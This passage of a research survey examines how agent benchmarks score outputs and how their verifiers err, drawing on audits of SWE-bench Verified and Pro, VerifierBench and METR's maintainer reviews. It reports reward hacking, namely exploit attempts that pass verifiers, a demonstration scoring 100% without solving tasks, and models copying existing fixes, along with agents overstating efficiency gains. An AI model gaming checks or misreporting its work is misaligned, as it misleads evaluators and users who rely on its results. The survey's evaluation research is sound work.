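F depends on whether the plan has the right format, and C on whether it meets the commonsense constraints. S measures the plan's general quality, and P measures how well it matches the traveller's preferences. Both S and P are weighted averages between 0 and 1. A plan with a format error gets a total score of −3, one that breaks a commonsense constraint gets 0, and a valid plan gets at least 2. Under a plain gate, a valid plan of the lowest quality would get the same score as an invalid one.

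Three specialists compared each of 1,468 pairs of valid plans. They came from a group of 203, each with at least two years of professional trip-planning experience. A program then tried combinations of 13 weights and kept the combination whose scores most often agreed with the majority choice for each pair.

The resulting score agreed with the majority on 60.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Two specialists agreed 71.7% of the time, but they could also reject both plans, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Qu and colleagues estimate that their score reaches 82% of the human ceiling. This estimate is probably too high, as in the study of interface improvements, because the formula treats a majority vote as one person's opinion.

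Asking an AI judge which plan was better worked about as well as using the fitted score. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the direct comparison matched the majority on 60.1% of pairs and the fitted score on 61.2%. The fitted score also has the advantage of rating each plan on its own and showing which criteria raised or lowered the result.

The fitted weights suggest what the specialists cared about. Within general quality, a sensible number of hours per day and short distances between stops each received 25% of the weight, while famous landmarks received less than 4%. For free-form requests, fulfilling the request had a multiplier of 1.4, compared with 1.0 for general quality. When the researchers had added preferences from a list to simple requests, meeting those preferences had a multiplier of only 0.1.

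These numbers are better read as rough priorities than exact weights. Both 0.1 and 1.4 lie at the edge of the range the program searched. One of the robustness tests is also weak evidence, because it scaled both multipliers by the same factor, which can't change the order of two valid plans.

### Checkable and subjective criteria

Automatic checks give the same result every time, which makes comparisons cleaner, but a benchmark that relies on them measures mainly what is easy to check. If it averages twelve checks of a report's format with two grades for its content, format makes up 86% of the score, so developers who want a higher score have good reason to work on formatting.

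Subjective criteria cover more of what people want but add noise. Suppose a judge's grades for single outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, and two systems differ in quality by 0.05. On 100 tasks each, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 × √(2/100), or about 0.04, so the judge could easily rank them wrongly. On 1,000 tasks each, it is about 0.013. More tasks reduce this noise, but they don't correct a judge's consistent bias or make up for a criterion the benchmark leaves out.

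Qu and colleagues measured how much the choice of criteria matters by ranking the same systems with the rules alone. This ranking was close to that of the full score for the simple requests with listed preferences (Kendall's τ = 0.85), but essentially unrelated to it for free-form requests (τ = −0.07). The weights partly explain this, because the judge's grade for fulfilling the request can contribute 1.4 of the 2.4 points available for quality. The rules and the judge therefore measure different things. The evidence for including the judge is the specialists' choices, which led to that large weight.

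A narrow score can still be useful. In a trial at Trip.com, the researchers' company, customers accepted 16.1% of the plans from the model trained with the rule-based scores, compared with 7.35% of those from the general-purpose model it replaced. The two models differed in other ways too, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring.

### When nearly everything passes

Once almost every output is valid, the validity check no longer distinguishes between systems. The gated score and the average over valid outputs become nearly equal, and the ranking depends on the graded criteria, including their noise and biases. A weighted sum can also shrink the apparent differences between systems. If validity has half the weight and every output is valid, quality scores of 0.6 and 0.8 become combined scores of 0.8 and 0.9.

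Graded criteria can saturate too, and one that barely affects the ranking on one set of tasks can decide it on another. The quality gate used by Lu and colleagues rejected only 2.1% of the patches that had passed the tests on public software projects, but 12.6% on a company's internal code. On the internal code, GPT-5.6 Terra passed the tests 21.4% of the time with each of two harnesses, Codex and OpenCode. After the quality gate, its success rate was 20.8% with Codex and 15.5% with OpenCode.

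A saturated check, one that no longer separates the leading systems, is worth keeping as a gate because systems may fail it again when conditions change. GPT-5.6 Luna went from 100% valid LEGO builds to under 1% when it lost access to its building tools. To separate the leading systems again, a designer can add harder constraints or require success on all of several attempts. Shen and colleagues also recommend reporting results by ability and field, since models with similar overall scores can have quite different weaknesses.

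## Errors in the verifiers themselves

Verifiers make mistakes, but the rules for combining scores treat every verdict as correct. A short calculation shows how these errors affect a benchmark's results.

### How errors change a pass rate

Suppose a share p of an agent's outputs is truly good, and the verifier accepts a share a of the good outputs and a share b of the bad ones. Then:

observed pass rate = pa + (1 − p)b

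The table uses a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, so the verifier rejects one in ten good outputs and accepts one in ten bad ones.

| Truly good outputs | Observed pass rate | Share of passes that are bad | Share of failures that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 68% | 1% |
| 60% | 58% | 7% | 14% |
| 80% | 74% | 3% | 31% |
| 95% | 86% | 1% | 68% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

The formula can also be written as b + p(a − b), so the verifier multiplies any true gap between two agents by a − b. Here, a 20-point gap between 60% and 80% shrinks to 16 points, and detecting it with the same confidence takes roughly one and a half times as many tasks. A perfect agent scores 90%, and an agent that never succeeds scores 10%.

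The last two columns show where to look for the verifier's errors. Most of a very weak agent's passes are false accepts, and most of a very strong agent's failures are false rejects.

The formula assumes that a and b are the same for every agent. If they aren't, errors can also create gaps between agents' scores. Suppose two agents both produce good work 80% of the time, but one tends to write solutions that resemble the reference. If the verifier accepts 95% of that agent's good outputs, 85% of the other's, and 10% of each agent's bad outputs, the scores are 78% and 70%.

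### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% the tests required particular details of the code, in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems.

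The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, though people often quote it for the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can't reject every good patch, but they may accept bad ones. Even the minimum is well above the 6% to 10% that Brand and Denain estimated in 2025.

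If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Overly strict tests can therefore favour models that were trained on the solution, so the verifier's errors can differ between agents.

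OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It retracted that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks by examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody looked as closely at the other 445 tasks, so both figures could be too low.

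A model can still pass a broken task. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have guessed an unstated detail, remembered it, or benefited from a test that was too easy.

### Four kinds of flaw

OpenAI sorted most of the flaws in SWE-bench Pro into four groups. Two of these groups cause false rejects most directly, and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has good examples of both.

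Overly strict tests enforce details that the request leaves open. One task asks for a diagram tool to read type hints in Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the human developer chose and the task description never mentions. A working patch that uses another name fails before the tests start.

When a prompt is underspecified, the tests enforce requirements that the prompt leaves out and an agent can't reasonably infer. In a task from the mathematics library SymPy, the human developer's change fixed three problems with one function. The task description covers only one, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

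Examples of the other two groups come from *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the LessWrong forum written the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Its author audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with Claude's help.

Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested behavior. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one can pass.

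A misleading prompt leads the agent towards behaviour that the tests reject. In a task from the software project flipt, the agent has to support a condition called "is not one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the condition should be true, but the test requires it to be false. The original developers later corrected this mistake, but the benchmark contains the earlier test. The fault here is in the test rather than the prompt, but an agent that follows the instructions still fails.

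### Why audits disagree about the main problem

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve published another audit of SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model set-ups attempt each task three times, and used an AI judge to decide whether each patch solved the problem. By this measure, the benchmark's tests accepted 8.5% of wrong patches and rejected 24% of correct ones. The figures for DeepSWE, Datacurve's own benchmark, were 0.3% and 1.1%.

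With a = 0.76 and b = 0.085, true success rates of 60% and 80% would appear as 49% and 62.5%, and a perfect agent would score 76%. But one model had scored 80.3% by July, so these rates can't apply to every agent and task. The sample of tasks was small, the judge may have made mistakes, and some models may have had access to solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied existing solutions.

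In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for false accepts in SWE-bench Verified. They used AI models to write additional tests, first to cover code that the original tests didn't reach and then to catch plausible but faulty patches that the tests missed. Among the patches by 30 leading agents, 11,041 had passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of those (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

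Some of these rejections are debatable. One task is to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a password that is not a text string, and 25 patches that had passed the old test fail it. The human developer's patch converts such passwords to text, but the paper's summary of the request doesn't mention them. Yu and colleagues looked for tests tied too closely to the reference patch and loosened them, but a stronger test can still replace false accepts with false rejects.

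Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) carried out a wider audit in *Veritas*. They took solutions known to be correct, damaged them in small ways, and ran the results through the official verifiers of six benchmarks. The table shows the main faults they confirmed.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed fault | Tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench (airline and banking) | 146 | Accepts a run with a missing step or a wrong value | 33 |
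| tau2-bench (airline and banking) | 146 | Gives full marks for doing nothing | 23 |
| DeepSWE | 106 | Gives full marks to the reference patch with one section removed | 36 |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | 82 | Accepts a wrong solution or rejects a correct one | 27 |
| MCP-Atlas, scored by an AI judge | 500 | Changes its verdict on identical input | 72 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | Accepts a faulty output | 6 |
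| TB-Science | 39 | Accepts a faulty output | 3 |

In one task from *Agents' Last Exam*, the agent has to assign transactions to customers. The verifier compares five totals but never checks the assignments, so it gives full marks even when every transaction is assigned to "unknown customer". Another verifier in the same benchmark gives zero to work that uses standard syntax.

DeepSWE looks almost perfect in Datacurve's audit but much worse in this one. Datacurve measured the share of real agents' wrong patches that passed the tests, while Zhang and colleagues counted the tasks on which at least one deliberately incomplete patch passed. Real agents may rarely leave out exactly the section that the tests overlook.

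Zhang and colleagues conclude that official verifiers are more often too lenient than too strict, while OpenAI's audits suggest the opposite. They probably differ because OpenAI concentrated on tasks that models failed, where false rejects are more likely to be found, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly tested damaged solutions, which can only reveal false accepts. Zhang and colleagues also tested correct alternatives, but some differed from the reference solution only by a harmless extra step, so they were unlikely to reveal an overly strict verifier. To determine which error is more common, an audit needs both wrong solutions and correct ones that differ greatly from the reference.

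### VerifierBench: verifiers written by AI models

Writing a verifier by hand is slow, and many tasks come without one, so researchers have started using AI models to write them. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. The tasks involved calling tools correctly, changing records or other parts of an environment, and fixing code. For each task, the model received the same instructions and environment as an agent solving it, and wrote a program that returned pass or fail. The model could try the program on submissions it created. The researchers then ran the program on hidden cases.

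| Hidden cases | Number | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | Pass |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Fail |
| Deliberate attempts to exploit the verifier | 798 | Fail |

About 69% of the 4,993 cases should fail, so plain accuracy would favour a verifier that rejects everything. The researchers instead calculate the percentage of good solutions accepted and the percentage of bad ones rejected for each task, average each over all tasks, and combine them:

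score = good solutions accepted + bad solutions rejected − 100

A verifier that rejects everything scores 0 + 100 − 100 = 0, and one that accepts everything also scores 0. A perfect verifier scores 100. The table shows six of the 19 models.

| Model | Good solutions accepted | Bad solutions rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
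| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 22.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Every model was better at rejecting bad solutions (79.2% to 96.3%) than at accepting good ones (21.1% to 70.2%). The rejection rate alone is a poor measure of a verifier's quality. For example, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro rejects almost as many bad solutions as GPT-5.6 Sol but accepts less than half as many good ones.

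The score is a − b from the earlier formula, expressed as a percentage. If a benchmark used verifiers with GPT-6 Astra's error rates, a true gap of 20 points between two agents would shrink to about 12, and a perfect agent would score 67%.

Averaged over the models, the verifiers accepted 79.2% of good solutions for tool calls, 40.2% for code and only 27.7% for changes to an environment. These rates may overstate how well the verifiers do, because 840 of the 1,344 valid variants differ from the reference only cosmetically, and verifiers would probably accept fewer solutions that take a different approach.

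The harness also affects the result. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2, the highest in the study, when it used Anthropic's Claude Code instead of the common set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 52.9 to 26.2 when it used OpenAI's Codex. More reasoning effort barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall score.

### Verifiers that reject everything

The false rejects are concentrated in certain tasks. For the nine models with detailed records, 88% to 96% of the false rejects came from verifiers that rejected every case they saw. In separate runs with GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 verifiers, about a third, rejected every case and were therefore useless. The figures imply that the model's other verifiers accepted roughly 97% of good solutions.

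A verifier that rejects everything gets a perfect score on bad solutions, including deliberate attempts to exploit it, so a developer who tests it only on bad solutions would think it works well. On tasks that change an environment, GPT-5.6 Sol's verifiers accepted none of the attempts to exploit them, but they also accepted only 23% of good solutions.

To find out why the models had not noticed, Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty verifiers and the records of how GPT-6 Astra wrote them. Each verifier contained a condition that the task didn't require. One had to check that an agent had picked out three office items in a customer's order. Its keyword list omitted headphones, so it found only two and rejected all nine good solutions.

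For eight of the 16 verifiers, the model had tested only solutions that met the verifier's unnecessary condition. In one coding task, the verifier rejected patches that changed certain files. The model's test patch edited a different file, so it passed. More test patches to that file would have passed too. Testing bad patches would not reveal the error either, because a bad patch rejected for the wrong reason still gets the expected verdict.

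For the other eight, the model submitted the verifier even though no good solution had passed during its own testing. One banking task allows the agent to look up a customer's dispute history, but the verifier treated this lookup as a forbidden action. The model's test solution didn't include the lookup, and it failed because the model had used up its 20 runs in the task's environment. The model acknowledged that its testing was incomplete. The verifier then rejected all nine good solutions.

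The researchers chose these 16 cases to explain known failures, so the cases don't show how common each cause is. They do suggest an easy safeguard, which is to refuse any verifier that has never accepted a complete, correct solution.

### Tests of real patches and attempts to write better verifiers

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency with agent-written patches. It collected 82,579 patches for 619 coding tasks and had models write tests for each task. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.6% of the incorrect patches, the highest rate among the models, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5's tests were more balanced, rejecting 85.9% of incorrect patches and accepting 66.8% of correct ones.

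GPT-5.6 Sol's tests judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of tasks, and no other model did better. This standard is demanding because the average task has 133 patches. If tests judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, they would get all 133 right on only 26% of tasks. Some apparent errors may also be reasonable readings of the request, because Lu and colleagues use the official tests to decide which patches are correct. In one case, a model's tests and the official tests disagreed about details that the request didn't specify.

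*Veritas* is also the name of the system Zhang and colleagues built to write better verifiers. It gives the model a precise description of the evidence the verifier will have, a library of rules for fields such as finance and air travel, and nine principles. One is to make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct work from wrong work.

On tau2-bench, the full system's agreement with the official verdicts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79, compared with 0.73 for the best of seven ordinary set-ups. This lead is smaller than the 0.08 difference between two identical runs of one of those set-ups. The principles had a much clearer effect. Without them, kappa fell to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the same software with none of the additions. The model used its extra information to write more checks, and these rejected more correct work. Even the full system accepted only 45% of the reference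 solutions on Terminal-Bench.

### Training against a fixed check

An agent can sometimes pass a check by exploiting a gap in it instead of doing the task. In VerifierBench, the models' verifiers accepted between 0.8% and 13.6% of deliberate attempts to exploit them. Zhang and colleagues cite a demonstration that scored 100% on three established benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, without solving any tasks. These results show that verifiers can be exploited, but they don't measure how often ordinary agents do so.

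Training can unintentionally make false accepts more common. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 20 are good and 80 bad. The verifier accepts all the good ones and 4 of the bad ones, so its false-accept rate is 5%. If training taught the model to produce only the kinds of output that had passed, in the same proportions, every output would pass but only 20 in 24, or 83%, would be good. The false-accept rate would rise to 100% even though the verifier hadn't changed, because the only bad outputs left would be the kinds it accepts.

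The result is worse if the bad outputs are easier to learn than the good ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by deliberately introducing errors into the verifier while training small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task where the true answer can always be calculated.

| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
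| Always rejects correct answers in one format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer that contains a particular word | Stops improving too early or falls almost to zero, depending on the word |

When the verifier accepted answers that were only close to correct, its false-accept rate rose to nearly 100% by about the 50th training step. Almost every attempt then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from. Training could collapse even when the false-accept rate started very low. Developers therefore can't use a verifier's error rate on a fixed set of outputs to judge whether it is safe for training.

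Dücker and colleagues held, without testing it, that false accepts do more harm in training than false rejects, and these experiments support that view. But false rejects are easy to avoid in arithmetic, because the model only has to write its answer in another format. To avoid them in coding, the model may have to guess something that isn't in the request.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, used two AI models to look for tests that might reject a correct fix in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks similar to those in SWE-bench. The researchers counted a fault only if the tests actually rejected an alternative patch that a model considered reasonable. They found faults in 55% of 2,001 tasks. This figure may be somewhat too high, because when two of the researchers checked a sample of 45 faults without seeing the AI verdicts, they both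 agreed with only 33.

In one task, the agent has to add a warning that a feature will be removed. The request doesn't specify the wording, but the test requires the exact sentence that the human developer wrote. In one group of eight training attempts, every attempt added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. Training on this group teaches the model to guess the developer's wording rather than to fix the software.

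Faults of this kind affected 74% of the tasks that the model never solved before training, but only 20% of those it sometimes solved. Developers often drop the tasks that a model never solves. This removes many faulty tasks, but those tasks would have done little harm, because when every attempt fails, there are no successes to compare with the failures. The faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves stay in the training set.

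The researchers trained the same model on three sets of 512 tasks and measured the average gain on two other benchmarks. The gain was 1.4 points with the original tasks, 0.9 points when other tasks replaced the never-solved ones, and 3.9 points with the audited tasks. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each set had only three training runs, but every run on the audited tasks gained more than any run on the original ones.

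False accepts were also common. At least 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong, but this share did not seem to grow during training. Where the researchers had written stronger tests, these rejected about 19% of passing patches throughout training. One likely reason is that each wrong patch broke something different, so the model had no single habit to learn. Training was also short, at 80 steps. Training with the stronger tests did not detectably change results on the other benchmarks, but those benchmarks may accept the same kinds of wrong patch.

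### Testing a verifier before release

Most coding benchmarks accept a task once its verifier passes the reference patch and fails the original code. Running several kinds of submission through the verifier tests it more fully.

| What to run | Required result | What a different result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Pass | A broken environment or a verifier that rejects everything |
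| Valid alternatives | Pass | An overly strict test |
| An empty or placeholder submission | Fail | A check that needs no real work |
| Near-misses, with one step missing or one value wrong | Fail | Low coverage |
| The same submission several times | The same verdict | An unstable check |
| All submissions again, after deleting one check from the verifier | At least one verdict changes | A check that no submission exercises |

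Before building VerifierBench, Yin and colleagues used a similar procedure on the existing verifiers and excluded 45 of their 267 initial tasks. The 45 included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In a simpler test, Zhang and colleagues gave the AI judge of MCP-Atlas the reference answers word for word, and it failed to give full credit on 25 of the 500 tasks.

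Testing a verifier on a single valid alternative solution is rarely enough to find out whether it rejects good work. If it wrongly rejects 20% of good solutions, five independent alternatives have a 67% chance of exposing the error (1 − 0.8⁵), and it takes 14 to reach 95%. Small variations on one reference solution are not independent, so it is better to have different people or models solve the task from the request alone. The auditor also has to examine the solutions that fail, because patches that have already passed the official tests can't reveal what those tests wrongly reject.

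The same applies after release. Reviewing the strongest agents' failures is an efficient way to find false rejects, but someone also has to review a sample of the passes. AI models can reduce this work. In the SWE-Gym audit, a single rating made without running any code matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks for Claude and 95% for GPT. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since the same models helped to reach the final verdicts.

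If the error rates are known, one can also correct a score by solving the first formula for p:

p = (observed pass rate − b) / (a − b)

If the observed rate is 74%, with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the true rate is 80%. But if the audit shows only that a lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the true rate could be anywhere from 75% to 85%. It is usually better to repair the verifier than to correct the rate for its errors.

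One repair is to add the missing requirement to the request. In the SWE-Gym audit, this worked for 184 of 588 tasks. For one of them, one added sentence raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts. The disadvantage is that the agent can no longer make that choice itself. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* also objects that the requirements added to SWE-Bench Pro often prescribe details that the tests never check.

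*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2026, is a revised set of 642 tasks. It restricts network access to stop agents from fetching existing fixes, and it grades every patch again in a clean environment so that agents get no credit for changes outside their patch. The best agent passed 99.4% of the tasks, so at most 0.6% are impossible to pass, but this result doesn't show how often the tests accept incorrect patches.

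## Outputs that pass the checks and still fall short

A test suite can be correct and still pass a patch that nobody would use, because it covers only part of what a project needs. Open-source projects are good for measuring this gap because researchers can compare a patch's test results with the decision of the project's maintainers, the developers who choose whether to merge it.

### A first comparison on 18 tasks

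METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made such a comparison in August 2025. Its *Research Update* covers 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. Each task had taken the original developers between 20 minutes and four hours, and 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of its attempts.

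METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's patches, each for a different task, to decide whether a project could merge them without changes. They judged that none could be merged, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| The main function is missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| The patch lacks adequate tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
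| Documentation is missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Faults outside the main functionality were about as common in patches that passed the checks as in those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need another 26 minutes to finish a patch that had passed, a third of the average time for the whole task.

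Four passing patches is a small sample. If half of all such patches were fit to merge, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable patches 6% of the time. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards for tests and documentation than much other software.

### Maintainers review 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a larger study with maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The main analysis covers 95 tasks and five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

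The maintainers worked on GitHub as usual and either accepted a patch or requested changes. They knew people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. METR made the review more lenient by removing debugging files the agents had left behind and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four passing patches in the earlier study.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged, and accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably about small matters that maintainers disagree on. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% instead of measuring it against 100%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

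On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores on the automatic tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These two gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large gap for pytest may reflect one person's standards.

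METR also expressed the results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes on tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgements. Both figures are rough, because the tasks in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

### What the adjustment assumes

Dividing by 68% assumes that the maintainers accept 68% of good patches and no bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that (0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10), or 41%, of the patches were good. The adjusted score of 50% would then be too high.

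The adjustment can also leave a model's score too low. The human patches were already part of the projects, so the maintainers may have recognised some of them. If they would otherwise have accepted only 60% of these patches, the same model should score 57%.

The sample of human patches is also small, so the 68% has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, which METR's confidence intervals don't account for. Across that range, the average gap between tests and maintainers would run from about 16 to 30 points. There is little doubt that the gap exists, but its size is uncertain.

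### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not properly fix the problem, it broke other code, or it was poorly written, for example because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without properly fixing the problem. Maintainers accepted only a few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

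These reasons call for different remedies. If a patch passes the tests but fails to fix the problem or breaks other code, that is a false accept, and better tests could catch it. But tests of a program's behaviour can't detect wordy code, however many there are.

METR concludes only that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues, not that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the code quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a proposed change, and they were reviewing old issues.

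### One valid patch rejected on 27 tasks

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks. The tests had rejected valid work on only one of these tasks, or 3.7%. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, most often tests that were too strict.

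Both results can be true because a patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad. OpenAI examined the tests, selecting tasks that its o3 model often failed and checking whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR examined particular patches and asked whether a maintainer would merge them.

Suppose 40% of failing patches belong to tasks with overly strict tests, 30% of those patches fix the problem, and maintainers would merge half of the patches that fix it. Then only 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 6% of the failing patches would be acceptable work, even though the tests were too strict for 40% of them.

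METR's sample was also small, and it was not random, because the patches came from a pilot and a later check. Even if the true rate were 10% of tasks, a random sample of 27 would have a 23% chance of containing at most one such task.

The main result would hold even if the tests wrongly rejected patches at a much higher rate. About 42% of the patches failed the tests. If maintainers would have merged 16% of those, the average adjusted score would rise by 10 points and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 14.

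### Whether newer models close the gap

In METR's data, scores on the automatic tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance by maintainers, so the gap seemed to be growing. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, and the trend is reversed for scikit-learn. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

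*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, July 2026) compared an older and a newer model from each of two companies on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. DeepSeek V3.2 also solved 133, and the older DeepSeek R1 solved 79. To compare quality fairly, the researchers used only tasks that both models in a pair had solved, 71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek.

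They measured the patches with CodeQL, which looks for problems such as security and reliability flaws, and CodeScene, which rates how easy code is to maintain. They also measured computing time and memory use. The newer models showed no consistent improvement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote shorter patches than Claude Sonnet 4 (a median of 3 changed lines, compared with 6), but DeepSeek V3.2 wrote longer ones than DeepSeek R1.

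However, the study could hardly have detected an improvement on CodeQL. The two Claude models' results differed on only 5 of the 71 tasks. Even if all five had favoured the newer model, the p-value would have been 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The comparison also leaves out the tasks that only the newer model solved.

CodeQL reported more problems after the patch than before it for 50.5% of the human patches, but for only 5% to 15% of each model's patches. The projects had merged all those human patches, so a CodeQL count is a poor substitute for a maintainer's opinion.

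The newest model in either study is Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Results for later models are encouraging but don't repeat METR's comparison. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, an AI judge of code quality rejected few passing patches on public projects but more on a company's internal code. The best scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen steeply. Testing whether the gap has closed for code would require maintainers to review current models' patches under the same blind conditions.

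### Fixes that people merged and measurements did not support

People sometimes accept work that would fail a measurement. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, September 2026) examined 1,262 changes in which coding agents tried to make public software more efficient, for example by reducing its running time or memory use. Of the 1,105 that had been merged or rejected, 57% were merged.

The researchers re-ran 30 of the merged fixes. They ran the old and new code 12 times each at each of three input sizes, and judged each fix by its results on the largest. A fix counted as successful only if it reduced resource use by at least 5%, the reduction was statistically reliable, and it achieved any specific gain the agent had claimed.

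| Result | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered | 18 |
| Improved, but by less than the agent claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain | 6 |
| Slower than before | 3 |

Whether a fix makes code faster can depend on the size of the input. One fix replaced a search that looked at every key in turn with a method meant to be faster. The new code was 4.8 times as fast on 600 keys but 9% slower on four, the number in the agent's own test. It could also miss a key that the old code would have found.

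Fourteen of the 30 fixes changed the code's behavior in ways that the description didn't mention. One of these changes affected a rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests. Once more than 1,024 clients were active, the limiter let a blocked client back in.

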